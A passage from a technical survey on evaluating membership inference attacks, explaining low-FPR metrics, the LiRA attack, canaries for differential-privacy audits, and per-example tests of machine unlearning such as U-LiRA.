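How low the FPR has to be depends on how rare members are. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula for precision, the share of flagged examples that really are members:

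$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where p is the share of members among all the candidates. One early attack had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of about 3% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. If half the candidates are members, its precision is 97%. If only a tenth are, its precision falls to 78%, so more than a fifth of the people it names were never in the data. With an FPR of 0.1% and the same TPR, precision would still be about 99%.

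The ranking changed when Carlini and colleagues rescored earlier attacks in this way. The table shows some of the results, including those for their own attack, LiRA.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Threshold for each example | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
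| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack on outliers has the lowest accuracy in the table by design. It picks out the 10% of pictures least like any other and makes no confident guess about the rest. Anyone choosing by balanced accuracy would have chosen the loss threshold instead, which identifies no members. At an FPR of 0.001%, however, the outlier attack also found no members.

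### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to do well at low false positive rates. For each example, the tester compares how models behave when trained with and without it.

1. The tester trains shadow models on random halves of the available data. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for CIFAR-10, so 128 had seen any given picture and 128 had not. The same 256 models serve for every picture.
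2. The tester records each shadow model's confidence p in the picture's correct label and rescales it to φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and rescaling spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
3. The tester fits two Gaussians (bell curves) to the rescaled values, one for the models that saw the picture and one for those that did not.
4. The tester queries the target model, rescales its confidence, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second:

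$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(p);\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}}\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(p);\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}\big)}.$$

5. The tester flags the picture as a member if Λ exceeds a threshold, which depends on the FPR the tester is willing to accept.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each curve, and N(x; μ, σ²) is the height of the curve at x.

Take two invented pictures. The first is an odd one, a frog half hidden by leaves. Models that never saw it have an average rescaled confidence of 1, and models that trained on it average 4. The second is a typical ship, for which the averages are 5 and 5.5. All four curves have a standard deviation of 1. The target model is 99% confident about the frog and 99.5% confident about the ship, which rescale to about 4.60 and 5.29. The ratios are

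$$\Lambda_{\text{frog}} = \frac{e^{-(4.60-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(4.60-1)^2/2}} \approx 540, \qquad \Lambda_{\text{ship}} = \frac{e^{-(5.29-5.5)^2/2}}{e^{-(5.29-5)^2/2}} \approx 1.02.$$

The frog is almost certainly a member. A model that hadn't trained on it would be this confident only about one time in 6,000. The ship's ratio is close to 1, so the model's confidence is almost no evidence of whether it trained on the ship. A loss threshold would rank the ship as the likelier member, because the model is slightly more confident about it.

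This calibration to each example's difficulty matters most at low FPRs, where the attacker can make very few mistakes. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false positives. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 500 pictures with the lowest loss included about 260 non-members, so easy pictures pushed the attack to about ten times that limit. LiRA gives easy pictures like the ship a ratio near 1 whether or not they are members, so the pictures on which training made a large difference rank above them.

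Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributes. Replacing the loss attack's single threshold with one for each example raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 0.0% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10, even though balanced accuracy fell. Rescaling and fitting Gaussians raised the TPR to 5.6%, and querying the model on mirrored and shifted copies of each picture as well raised it to 8.4%. Setting a separate threshold for each class of picture improved AUC by about two points but did not improve the TPR at low FPRs, because a class still contains both easy and hard pictures.

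Thresholding the true likelihood ratio gives the highest possible TPR at any chosen FPR, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. LiRA only approximates that ratio, since it reduces the model's behaviour to one confidence value and assumes that the values follow a bell curve. This assumption lets the tester estimate events rarer than the shadow models can show directly. A tester who relies on counting alone with 256 models can't set an FPR below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the curve fits at its far end, where there is little data to check it.

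A version of the attack that needs less computation uses only shadow models that never saw the example. The tester calculates the probability that such a model would be at least as confident on the example as the target is, and flags the example if that probability is very small. This version found 7.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% for the full attack. Its shadow models serve the same purpose as reference models in a removal audit.

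LiRA also helps explain which examples are most exposed. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures to the CIFAR-10 training data and measured how far apart the two bell curves were for each picture. The curves nearly coincided for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, were somewhat further apart for similar pictures from another collection, and were much further apart for pictures with random wrong labels. But Krishnan and colleagues found that the facts most frequent in the training data were the hardest to unlearn, so the examples most exposed to membership inference are not necessarily the ones most likely to survive a removal method.

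### How reporting changed

*BudgetLeak* (2025), a paper on an attack against systems that look up documents before answering, describes low-FPR reporting as widely used. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, call TPR at low FPR the primary standard for privacy audits. Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference is a weak threat in practice, partly because an attack can classify the same example differently between training runs, but they too report a consensus on measuring TPR at a very low FPR. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) gives a reason for auditors to use this measure: an attack can separate members from non-members well on average and still be unsuitable for an audit if most of its positive findings are wrong.

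Researchers disagree about what counts as a low false positive rate. In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.01% and zero. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026), which covers attacks that read a device's power consumption, uses a false positive rate of 1%. *AudioTrace* (2026), which covers models that process sound, uses 5%.

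The size of the test set limits how low a false positive rate (FPR) can usefully be set. *AudioTrace* has 645 non-member recordings, so an FPR of 5% allows 32 false positives and an FPR of 0.1% would allow none. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) had 10,000 non-members and decided that results below an FPR of 0.1%, or ten false positives, were too unstable to use. An auditor who ran the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio on a reference model would face the same limit, because 0.1% of them is about one question.

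Recent results show that the choice of measure still changes which attack looks best. Golbari and colleagues compared their attack with a simpler one based on gradient size, which measures how much training on an example would change the model's weights. Both had an AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10, but at an FPR of 0.01%, their attack found 2.76% of members and the simpler one found 0.11%. Kravchik Taub and colleagues tested their attack on AlexNet, an older image classifier, with CIFAR-100. Its AUC was slightly lower than that of the method it builds on (0.653 compared with 0.675), but at an FPR of 1%, it found 30.49% of members and the earlier method found 1.56%.

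Low-FPR scores can also show that a model has become safer. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, ran LiRA on image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation, which randomly crops, mirrors or partly covers the training pictures. Without augmentation, LiRA found 19.56% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. With every form of augmentation they tried, it found 0.18%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The model's accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 76.55% to 89.15%.

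### What AUC is still used for

Nearly all of these papers still report AUC, usually beside a low-FPR result. Two reviews, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) and *SoK* (2026), recommend reporting both. A few papers put the averages first. *AutoMIA* (2026) uses AUC for its main comparisons and reports TPR at 5% FPR only in an appendix. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) lists accuracy, precision, TPR, FPR and AUC as its measures without fixing the FPR at a low value.

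AUC is convenient for comparing many models at once because it needs no choice of threshold. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to run LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They chose AUC as their main measure because TPRs at many FPRs are hard to show clearly in one graph. Under typical training conditions, AUC peaked across the model sizes at 0.699, for 85 million weights, and was 0.553 at about 1 billion. They also published TPRs at fixed FPRs, and warn that a very small TPR can change a lot when only a few examples are classified differently.

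Researchers can also compute AUC on part of the data. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) ranks the candidates before the attack and reports the largest top-ranked group on which the attack meets a target, such as an AUC above 0.90. An attack that looks weak on the whole dataset may meet that target on a small group, and the group's size roughly indicates how many people are at risk.

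Chen and colleagues reserve balanced accuracy for cases where a false alarm and a missed member are equally harmful. When a missed member does more harm, they reverse the low-FPR measure by fixing the share of members the attack may miss, for example at 0.1%, and reporting how many non-members it correctly clears. Their examples are a copyright owner looking for every copied work and a developer removing unauthorised data from a training set. An auditor looking for dangerous knowledge has a similar reason to worry about misses, since an intact item that the test fails to flag stays in the model. However, none of these measures describes the risk to one particular person, and the low-FPR score is still an average over all members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) makes a related complaint that existing metrics don't convey individual privacy.

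## Why can a low-false-positive score still hide one exposed example?

The true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR) is a share of all members. If a model exposes ten people out of 1,000, that share is 1%. If the developer then adds 99,000 people whom the model does not expose, the share falls to 0.01%, although the first ten are just as exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, by Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, raises this objection to the measure, which Carlini and colleagues had proposed. It argues that someone whose own record leaks has little reason to care whether 0.1% or 10% of the other records leak too.

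### A defence that betrays one person

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". A defence here is any way of training or running a model that is meant to make membership inference harder. Theirs picks one record, x̂, and publishes a single digit, which is 1 if the training data include that record and 0 if they do not.

This is useless as a model, but a researcher can score it like any other defence. An attacker who reads the output knows for certain whether x̂ was a member and learns nothing about anyone else. Over a dataset D, half of it members and half non-members, every attack therefore satisfies

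$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|},$$

where |D| is the number of records.

The bound follows from a short calculation. The attacker can only guess about the other records, so it flags the same fraction q of the members and non-members among them. If x̂ is one of the n members, the attacker always flags it, so the TPR exceeds the FPR by (1 − q)/n. If x̂ is one of the n non-members, the attacker always leaves it unflagged, so the gap is q/n. Each case happens half the time, so the average gap is 1/(2n), which is 1/|D|.

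| Records in the dataset | Average gap between TPR and FPR | Highest average TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR for x̂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point | 1.1% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0.002 percentage points | 0.102% | 100% |

With 50,000 records, an attacker who guesses at an FPR of 0.1% flags about 25 of the 25,000 members, give or take five. One exposed example adds only one true positive, which is too few to distinguish from chance variation. The defence therefore passes the evaluation, and the developer could improve its score by collecting more data.

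### Following one picture through 20,000 models

Real models are less extreme, but their exposure is very uneven. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr measured it with 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used 64 of the classifiers as shadow models for the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) and attacked the other 19,936. They summarised the same attack scores in two ways.

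The usual summary sets one threshold for all the pictures, and by that measure the attack found about 4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. The other summary follows each picture x through all the models and gives it a threshold of its own, T_x:

$$\text{TPR}_x = \Pr\big[A(f,x) > T_x \mid x \in D_{\text{in}}\big], \qquad \text{FPR}_x = \Pr\big[A(f,x) > T_x \mid x \notin D_{\text{in}}\big].$$

Here A(f, x) is the attack's score for picture x on model f. The picture stays fixed, and the probabilities are over the random choice of training set and the randomness of training. An FPR of 0.1% now means that the attack wrongly flags this picture in one of every 1,000 models that never trained on it.

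For the most exposed picture, the TPR at that setting was 99.9%, while the population score was 4%. An attacker could almost always tell whether a model had trained on that picture. LiRA already fits its test to each picture, so the difference comes entirely from how the researchers summarised the results. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck", a bird sitting on a car and a boat on dry land.

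### Canaries as an affordable substitute

Few testers can train 20,000 models. To measure an FPR of 0.1% for a single picture, a tester needs well over 1,000 models that did not train on it. Even in this experiment, each picture was absent from only about 10,000 of the attacked models, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about ten false positives.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr propose using canaries, examples planted in the training data to measure their exposure. They replaced 500 ordinary pictures with canaries and trained 64 models, using each canary in half of them and the other 49,500 pictures in all of them. Each model was the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. That gives 32,000 verdicts, of which 16,000 concern non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false positives. The TPR is still an average over 500 examples, but the tester chooses them so that all are about as exposed as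 the most exposed natural example.

Testing the 500 most exposed natural pictures as a group understates the exposure of the worst one. Their combined true-positive rate was 63%, because exposure drops steeply after the first few pictures and the rest lower the average. A tester would also have to train thousands of models to identify those 500. A test that used randomly mislabelled pictures as canaries came close to the single worst picture's result with 64 models.

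Mislabelled pictures work as canaries because a model can learn them only by memorising them. A model trained on a frog labelled "ship" tends to be confident in that label, while a model that wasn't trained on it gives the label a low probability. The canaries also have to be independent of one another. Five hundred pictures of boats on dry land would teach the model that boats can be on land, so none of them would be unusual any more. Random wrong labels follow no pattern, so learning one doesn't help the model predict the others.

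### Five defences tested again

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr used this method to retest four published privacy defences and one training technique that people might assume protects privacy. HAMP discourages confident predictions during training and scrambles the confidence values the model reveals. RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling below a set level. SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions. The predictions for each picture come only from models that were not trained on it. Data-free distillation trains its final model entirely on synthetic pictures. Self-supervised learning, tested in two versions called SimCLR and MoCo, trains most of the model's weights on pictures without labels.

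| Defence | Canaries used | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary pictures and standard LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries and suitable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Mislabelled | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Mislabelled | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Mislabelled, with duplicates | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | Mislabelled | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | From another collection | 5.8% | 40.6% |
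| Self-supervised (MoCo) | From another collection | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| None | Mislabelled | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Data-free distillation has the best score on ordinary pictures and nearly the worst on canaries. Researchers had argued that it protects privacy because its synthetic pictures do not look like the originals.

Canaries account for only part of some increases in the table, because some of the attacks changed as well. LiRA needs confidence values, which HAMP scrambles, so Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr attacked HAMP using only its predicted labels. That nearly tripled the TPR on ordinary pictures. For MoCo, an attack aimed directly at the part of the model trained without labels raised the TPR on ordinary pictures from 2.0% to 23.6%, and canaries raised it to 65.0%. For RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation, they used LiRA throughout, so the whole increase comes from the canaries.

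The right canary depends on the defence. Self-supervised learning largely ignores labels, and its models gave mislabelled canaries their assigned label only 1.3% of the time. Mislabelling therefore reveals almost nothing, so Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr used unfamiliar pictures from another collection, ImageNet. SELENA's first stage provably reveals nothing about a picture to an attacker who queries only that picture. But a model trained on a mislabelled picture may repeat the mistake on a near-duplicate, and the mistake then reaches the final model. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%, and giving each one a duplicate raised it to 52.7%. The score was held down because each duplicate was present only half the time. When every model's training data contained the duplicates, the attack was almost perfect.

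The SELENA paper considered such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr found some in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird mislabelled "airplane". They did not check whether the most exposed natural image is as exposed as the canaries, which would have required training thousands of defended models. The canary scores therefore show how badly each defence can fail on a certain kind of example, and a tester has to judge whether real data contain such examples.

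### A limit that covers every example

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the most exposed example. It requires that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any outcome of training. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

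$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data and every set of outcomes S. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

To see what this means for an attacker, let S be the outcomes in which an attack flags example x. If D contains x and D′ does not, the definition becomes

$$\text{TPR}_x \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}_x + \delta.$$

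With an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ, no attack on any example can have a TPR above 0.27% if ε is 1, 0.74% if ε is 2, or 5.5% if ε is 4. If ε is 8, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit at this FPR. This guarantee holds for each example separately, so safe examples can't dilute it.

A version of name and shame that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n always exposes somebody. Each person's risk is only 1/n, however, so the method satisfies the definition with a δ of about 1/n. A meaningful guarantee therefore needs a δ far below 1/n.

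The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits how much each example can affect a training step and then adds random noise. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model. Aerni and colleagues ran DP-SGD with so little noise that its guarantee was meaningless, with an ε above 3,000 in one case and above 100 million in another. DP-SGD still protected the canaries better than any of the five defences. The attack found 2.7% of them in a model with 88% accuracy and 9.5% in a model with 91% accuracy. When the researchers pushed accuracy close to 92%, the attack found 63.2%.

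These results show that a proved guarantee can be far weaker than the protection a model gives against known attacks. A proof can also be wrong, or the software may not do what the proof assumes. Researchers therefore audit private training methods by attacking them. Rearranging the inequality, and ignoring δ, gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack gives a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, either the proof or the software contains an error.

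The choice of examples greatly affects the lower bound on ε. On ordinary pictures, RelaxLoss had a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.1%, which implies an ε of at least ln 22, or 3.1. On canaries, its TPR of 74.1% at the same FPR implies an ε of at least 6.6. Neither figure allows for sampling error. The two bounds are consistent, but an auditor who used only ordinary pictures would see much less of the leak, so a low audit result does not prove that ε is low.

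### Auditing with a single training run

In a traditional audit, researchers pick one example and train hundreds or thousands of models with and without it. Steinke and colleagues use only one training run by testing many examples at once.

1. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. The auditor trains one model and gives each canary a score, such as how much training lowered the loss on it.
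3. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates the smallest ε that could plausibly allow so many.

The last step works because, if δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

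which is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98.2% for an ε of 4.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. For models with a proved ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower limits on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. The auditor was unusually powerful because it could watch every training step and insert artificial updates. An auditor that could only add pictures and see the final model got much weaker results, especially when the training data also contained many ordinary pictures.

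Testing many canaries in one run saves much computation, but it again averages across them. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proves that such an audit can miss three kinds of leak and gives a simple program as an example of each.

- One program publishes a single random record, a variant of name and shame. The auditor has to make many guesses to get a statistically convincing result, and nearly all of them concern records about which the program revealed nothing. Accuracy approaches 50%.
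- Another publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor's expected accuracy is 1/2 + p/2, or 50.5% if p is 1%, because a single run will probably not show the leak.
- The last reports only whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even. Someone who knew every entry but one could work out the missing entry. The auditor knows none of them, so accuracy stays at 50%.

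Letting the auditor abstain helps when a model exposes many examples, but not when it exposes only one. A single guess is correct by luck half the time, so one correct guess is very weak evidence. Under Steinke and colleagues' formula, five correct guesses out of five show with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 0.2. A hundred correct guesses out of a hundred raise that lower bound to about 3.5, even if the model reveals all hundred examples with certainty and its true ε is infinite.

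Even without such extreme leaks, the one-run method can underestimate ε. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that it does so for simple Gaussian noise, one of the basic tools of differential privacy. In an idealised case of this kind, Steinke and colleagues got at most 2.675 when the exact value was 4.38. Keinan and colleagues improve the method by telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, which makes the remaining canaries easier to separate. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) instead chooses canaries that are easy to detect but have little effect on one another. These canaries give better results than earlier designs, though one-run audits remain weaker than audits with many runs.

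### Canaries for language models

A canary for a language model is a planted piece of text. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, used such canaries to study something close to capability removal, namely whether models lose track of examples as training continues without them. They note that testing ordinary examples would measure only average forgetting. They score a canary s by its exposure,

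$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |\mathcal{S}| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s),$$

where 𝒮 is the set of secrets the tester might have planted, and the rank is the canary's place when the tester sorts them all from lowest loss to highest. With about a million possible secrets, a canary in first place has an exposure of 20, and one in the middle has an exposure of 1. In a language model with 110 million weights, the exposure of random strings fell as training went on, whether the model had seen a string once or up to 100 times. Jagielski and colleagues also show that k-means, a simple method for grouping data, can keep a detectable trace of an example forever in the worst case.

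Mislabelled pictures have no obvious equivalent in text. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) said it was unclear how to design canaries for modern language models, and used tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced canaries that models memorise easily. For a model with a proved ε of 4, its audit gave a lower limit on ε of about 1 without looking inside the model.

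The strangest text does not always make the best canary. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. For canaries, they had a model write fake office emails at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Their fine-tuning method trained only a small set of added weights, which often couldn't memorise strings of random tokens. Unusual emails that kept some patterns of real text were easier to learn. The best temperature rose as they trained more weights.

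The best canary also depended on the attack. High temperatures worked best for membership inference, and moderate ones for getting a model to complete a canary's last ten tokens. Other kinds of audit need different canaries. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) covers developers who release text written by a model instead of the model itself. The model must memorize the canary, and the canary must also influence the released text. *ContextLeak* (2025) covers private examples placed in a model's prompt, and has the model give one answer if the canary is among them and another if not.

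Mitchell and colleagues also ran a test in which the choice of canary determined whether a model passed the audit. They trained a small Gemma model with DP-SGD and very little noise. They treated leakage as worrying once an attack did better than a 75% TPR at a 25% FPR, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. Only attacks using their own canaries exceeded that threshold, so an auditor using any of the older types they tried would have found nothing worrying about the same model. They conclude that passing an audit is necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private.

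Auditors can't plant canaries in the training data of a model that has already been trained. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings that already occur in the training text. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format and use them as non-members, without retraining the model.

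An audit that relies on typical text can miss the passages most at risk. Google DeepMind trained *VaultGemma*, a language model with a billion weights, entirely with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 for each training sequence, or block of text. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), found no detectable memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi accept that this result fits the guarantee but argue that the test probably missed the sequences a model is most likely to memorise. According to Diwan's summary, the tested sequences probably appeared only once in the training data, and language models almost never memorise such text.

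The guarantee weakens quickly when a passage is repeated. For a passage that occurs in one sequence, an ε of 2 limits the TPR to 0.74% at an FPR of 0.1%. If the passage occurs in three sequences, the inequality applies three times, so e² becomes e⁶ and the limit rises to about 40%.

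## What do tests made example by example find after unlearning?

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) compares models trained on an example with models trained without it. An unlearned model fits neither group, because it was trained on the example and then put through a procedure meant to cancel the effect. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) therefore adapted LiRA into U-LiRA, which compares models that learned and then unlearned an example with models trained without it. If both groups give the example similar confidence, then by this test the unlearning worked for that example.

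Most earlier researchers judged unlearning with one rule for all examples, such as a single threshold on the model's confidence. In U-LiRA, a per-example test, the tester fits a separate rule to each example. It uses the same calculation as LiRA, but with different groups of shadow models. If unlearning were perfect, the two bell curves would coincide and the likelihood ratio would be 1 for every example.

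### Ten thousand unlearned models

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-18, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They made 40 unlearned copies of each classifier, and each copy had to forget a different random set of 200 pictures from one class. Half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned models served as shadow models and half as targets. For every picture in the class, the tester had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

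They compared U-LiRA with the strongest shared-rule attack they found in the unlearning literature. That attack learns to tell forgotten pictures from unseen ones using half of each group, then classifies the other half. It has an advantage over U-LiRA because it learns from the target model itself, while U-LiRA has to learn from other models.

Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods were SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping those on the retain set the same, and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which continues training on the retain set with a penalty that shrinks many weights to zero. Against these methods, the accuracy of the shared-rule attack fell below 55%, which looks close to guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the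 shared rule scored 54%, for example, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. Hayes and colleagues had already discarded every run that failed the method's own criteria for success, so a developer would have accepted all of these models as unlearned.

Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a developer choosing between two methods may not need thousands of shadow models. But an auditor deciding whether a model is safe needs to know how large the leak is, and the attack that takes less compute understated it by a factor of two or three.

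U-LiRA's accuracy is also an average, so Hayes and colleagues looked at pictures one at a time. For each of the 5,000 pictures in the class, they averaged the attack's estimate of the probability that the picture had been in the training data across 100 models, before and after the models unlearned it. Most pictures became less exposed, but under every unlearning method some became more exposed. When they repeated the experiment using SCRUB on two other classes, some pictures again kept a probability far above the one-half that perfect unlearning would give.

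Unlearning also made many of the retained pictures easier to identify as training data. This happened to more than half of them under SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, and to nearly 70% under NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. This is probably because all three methods train the model further on the retained pictures, so it memorises them more thoroughly.

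U-LiRA can also fail, because it assumes that the rescaled confidences follow a bell curve, and unlearning can give them another shape. In an artificial example with two peaks, U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that made no assumption about the shape was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real picture, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%. So when U-LiRA finds nothing, the reason may be that the bell curve fits the confidences badly.

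### Why one stopping point cannot suit every example

The results for a language model were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts with good answers and 300 planted examples: 100 random strings, 100 invented personal details (such as somebody's salary) and 100 false answers (such as that the moon is made of cheese). The model memorised all 300. The researchers then made it unlearn one group at a time, either by raising the loss on that group or by training further on the retained examples.

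For the personal details and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below about 80%. The exact percentages are rough because the test used only ten shadow models on each side, but unlearning had clearly failed. For the random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after the model trained for two more passes over the retained examples, then rose again, and by the tenth pass it was as high as before unlearning.

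After two passes, the model's loss on the random strings was about the same as that of a model that had never seen them. Further unlearning pushed the loss well above that level. The unusually high loss then identified the strings as reliably as the unusually low loss had before unlearning. Unlearning therefore has to stop at the right moment, which differs from one example to another.

Take two invented examples on which a model that never saw them would have a loss of 5. Both start at a loss of 1. Each step of unlearning raises the first by 1 and the second by 0.5, so the first reaches 5 after four steps and the second after eight. A developer who stops when the average loss reaches 5 will stop after about 5.3 steps:

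| | First example | Second example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before unlearning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss after 5.3 steps | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Loss if never seen | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The average loss is exactly right, but the loss on each of the two examples is wrong. If the loss on each example typically varies by 0.5 among models that never saw it, a per-example test would flag both. SCRUB's stopping rule also relies on averages, ending unlearning when the model's accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar pictures it never saw.

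Hayes and colleagues tried to give each example its own stopping point. For each random string, they calculated the average loss among models that had not been trained on it, and they stopped unlearning the string once its loss exceeded that average. They ended unlearning altogether when more than half of the strings had dropped out. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. The loss on many strings kept rising after they dropped out, probably because the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string. Even perfect stopping points would leave some variation between runs, since the order of the training data alone can change the result for a picture.

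### How a test of distributions can pass a flawed model

TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning in language models, compares whole distributions of scores rather than averages. It uses questions about invented authors. For each question in the forget set, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to wrong answers relative to the right one, then repeats this for a reference model that never trained on the forget set. TOFU's measure of "forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the two sets of scores. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between them, which counts as successful forgetting.

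The test statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|,$$

where F(x) is the share of questions with a score of x or less. With 400 questions, each one accounts for 1/400 of the curve, however extreme its score. Five intact questions can therefore change D by at most 5/400, or 0.0125. For two sets of 400 scores, the usual 5% critical value is

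$$1.358 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{400}} \approx 0.096.$$

Chance alone typically produces a D of about 0.06. Five intact questions would raise that to 0.074 at most, still well below the critical value. If the curves were otherwise identical, the test could detect a difference at the 5% level only if at least 39 questions stayed intact.

The test also doesn't account for which question received which score. Suppose the reference model has low scores on 200 questions and high scores on the other 200, and the unlearned model has the same scores with the two groups swapped. All 400 questions have the wrong score, but the two curves are identical and D is zero. To find this kind of error, the tester has to compare the two models' scores on each question.

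The organisers of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, made that comparison. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring. The competition used a model that estimated people's ages from face photographs. The 1,121 teams, who had no access to the model or the photographs, submitted code to make the model forget the photographs of certain people. The organisers ran each team's method 512 times and trained 512 models without those photographs. For every forgotten photograph, they then had 512 confidence values from the unlearned models and 512 from the retrained ones.

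For each photograph, they tried many simple rules for telling the two sets of values apart. Some rules used one threshold, and others used two, because some methods bunched the unlearned values together in the middle of the range. They converted each rule's error rates into an ε like the one in differential privacy:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

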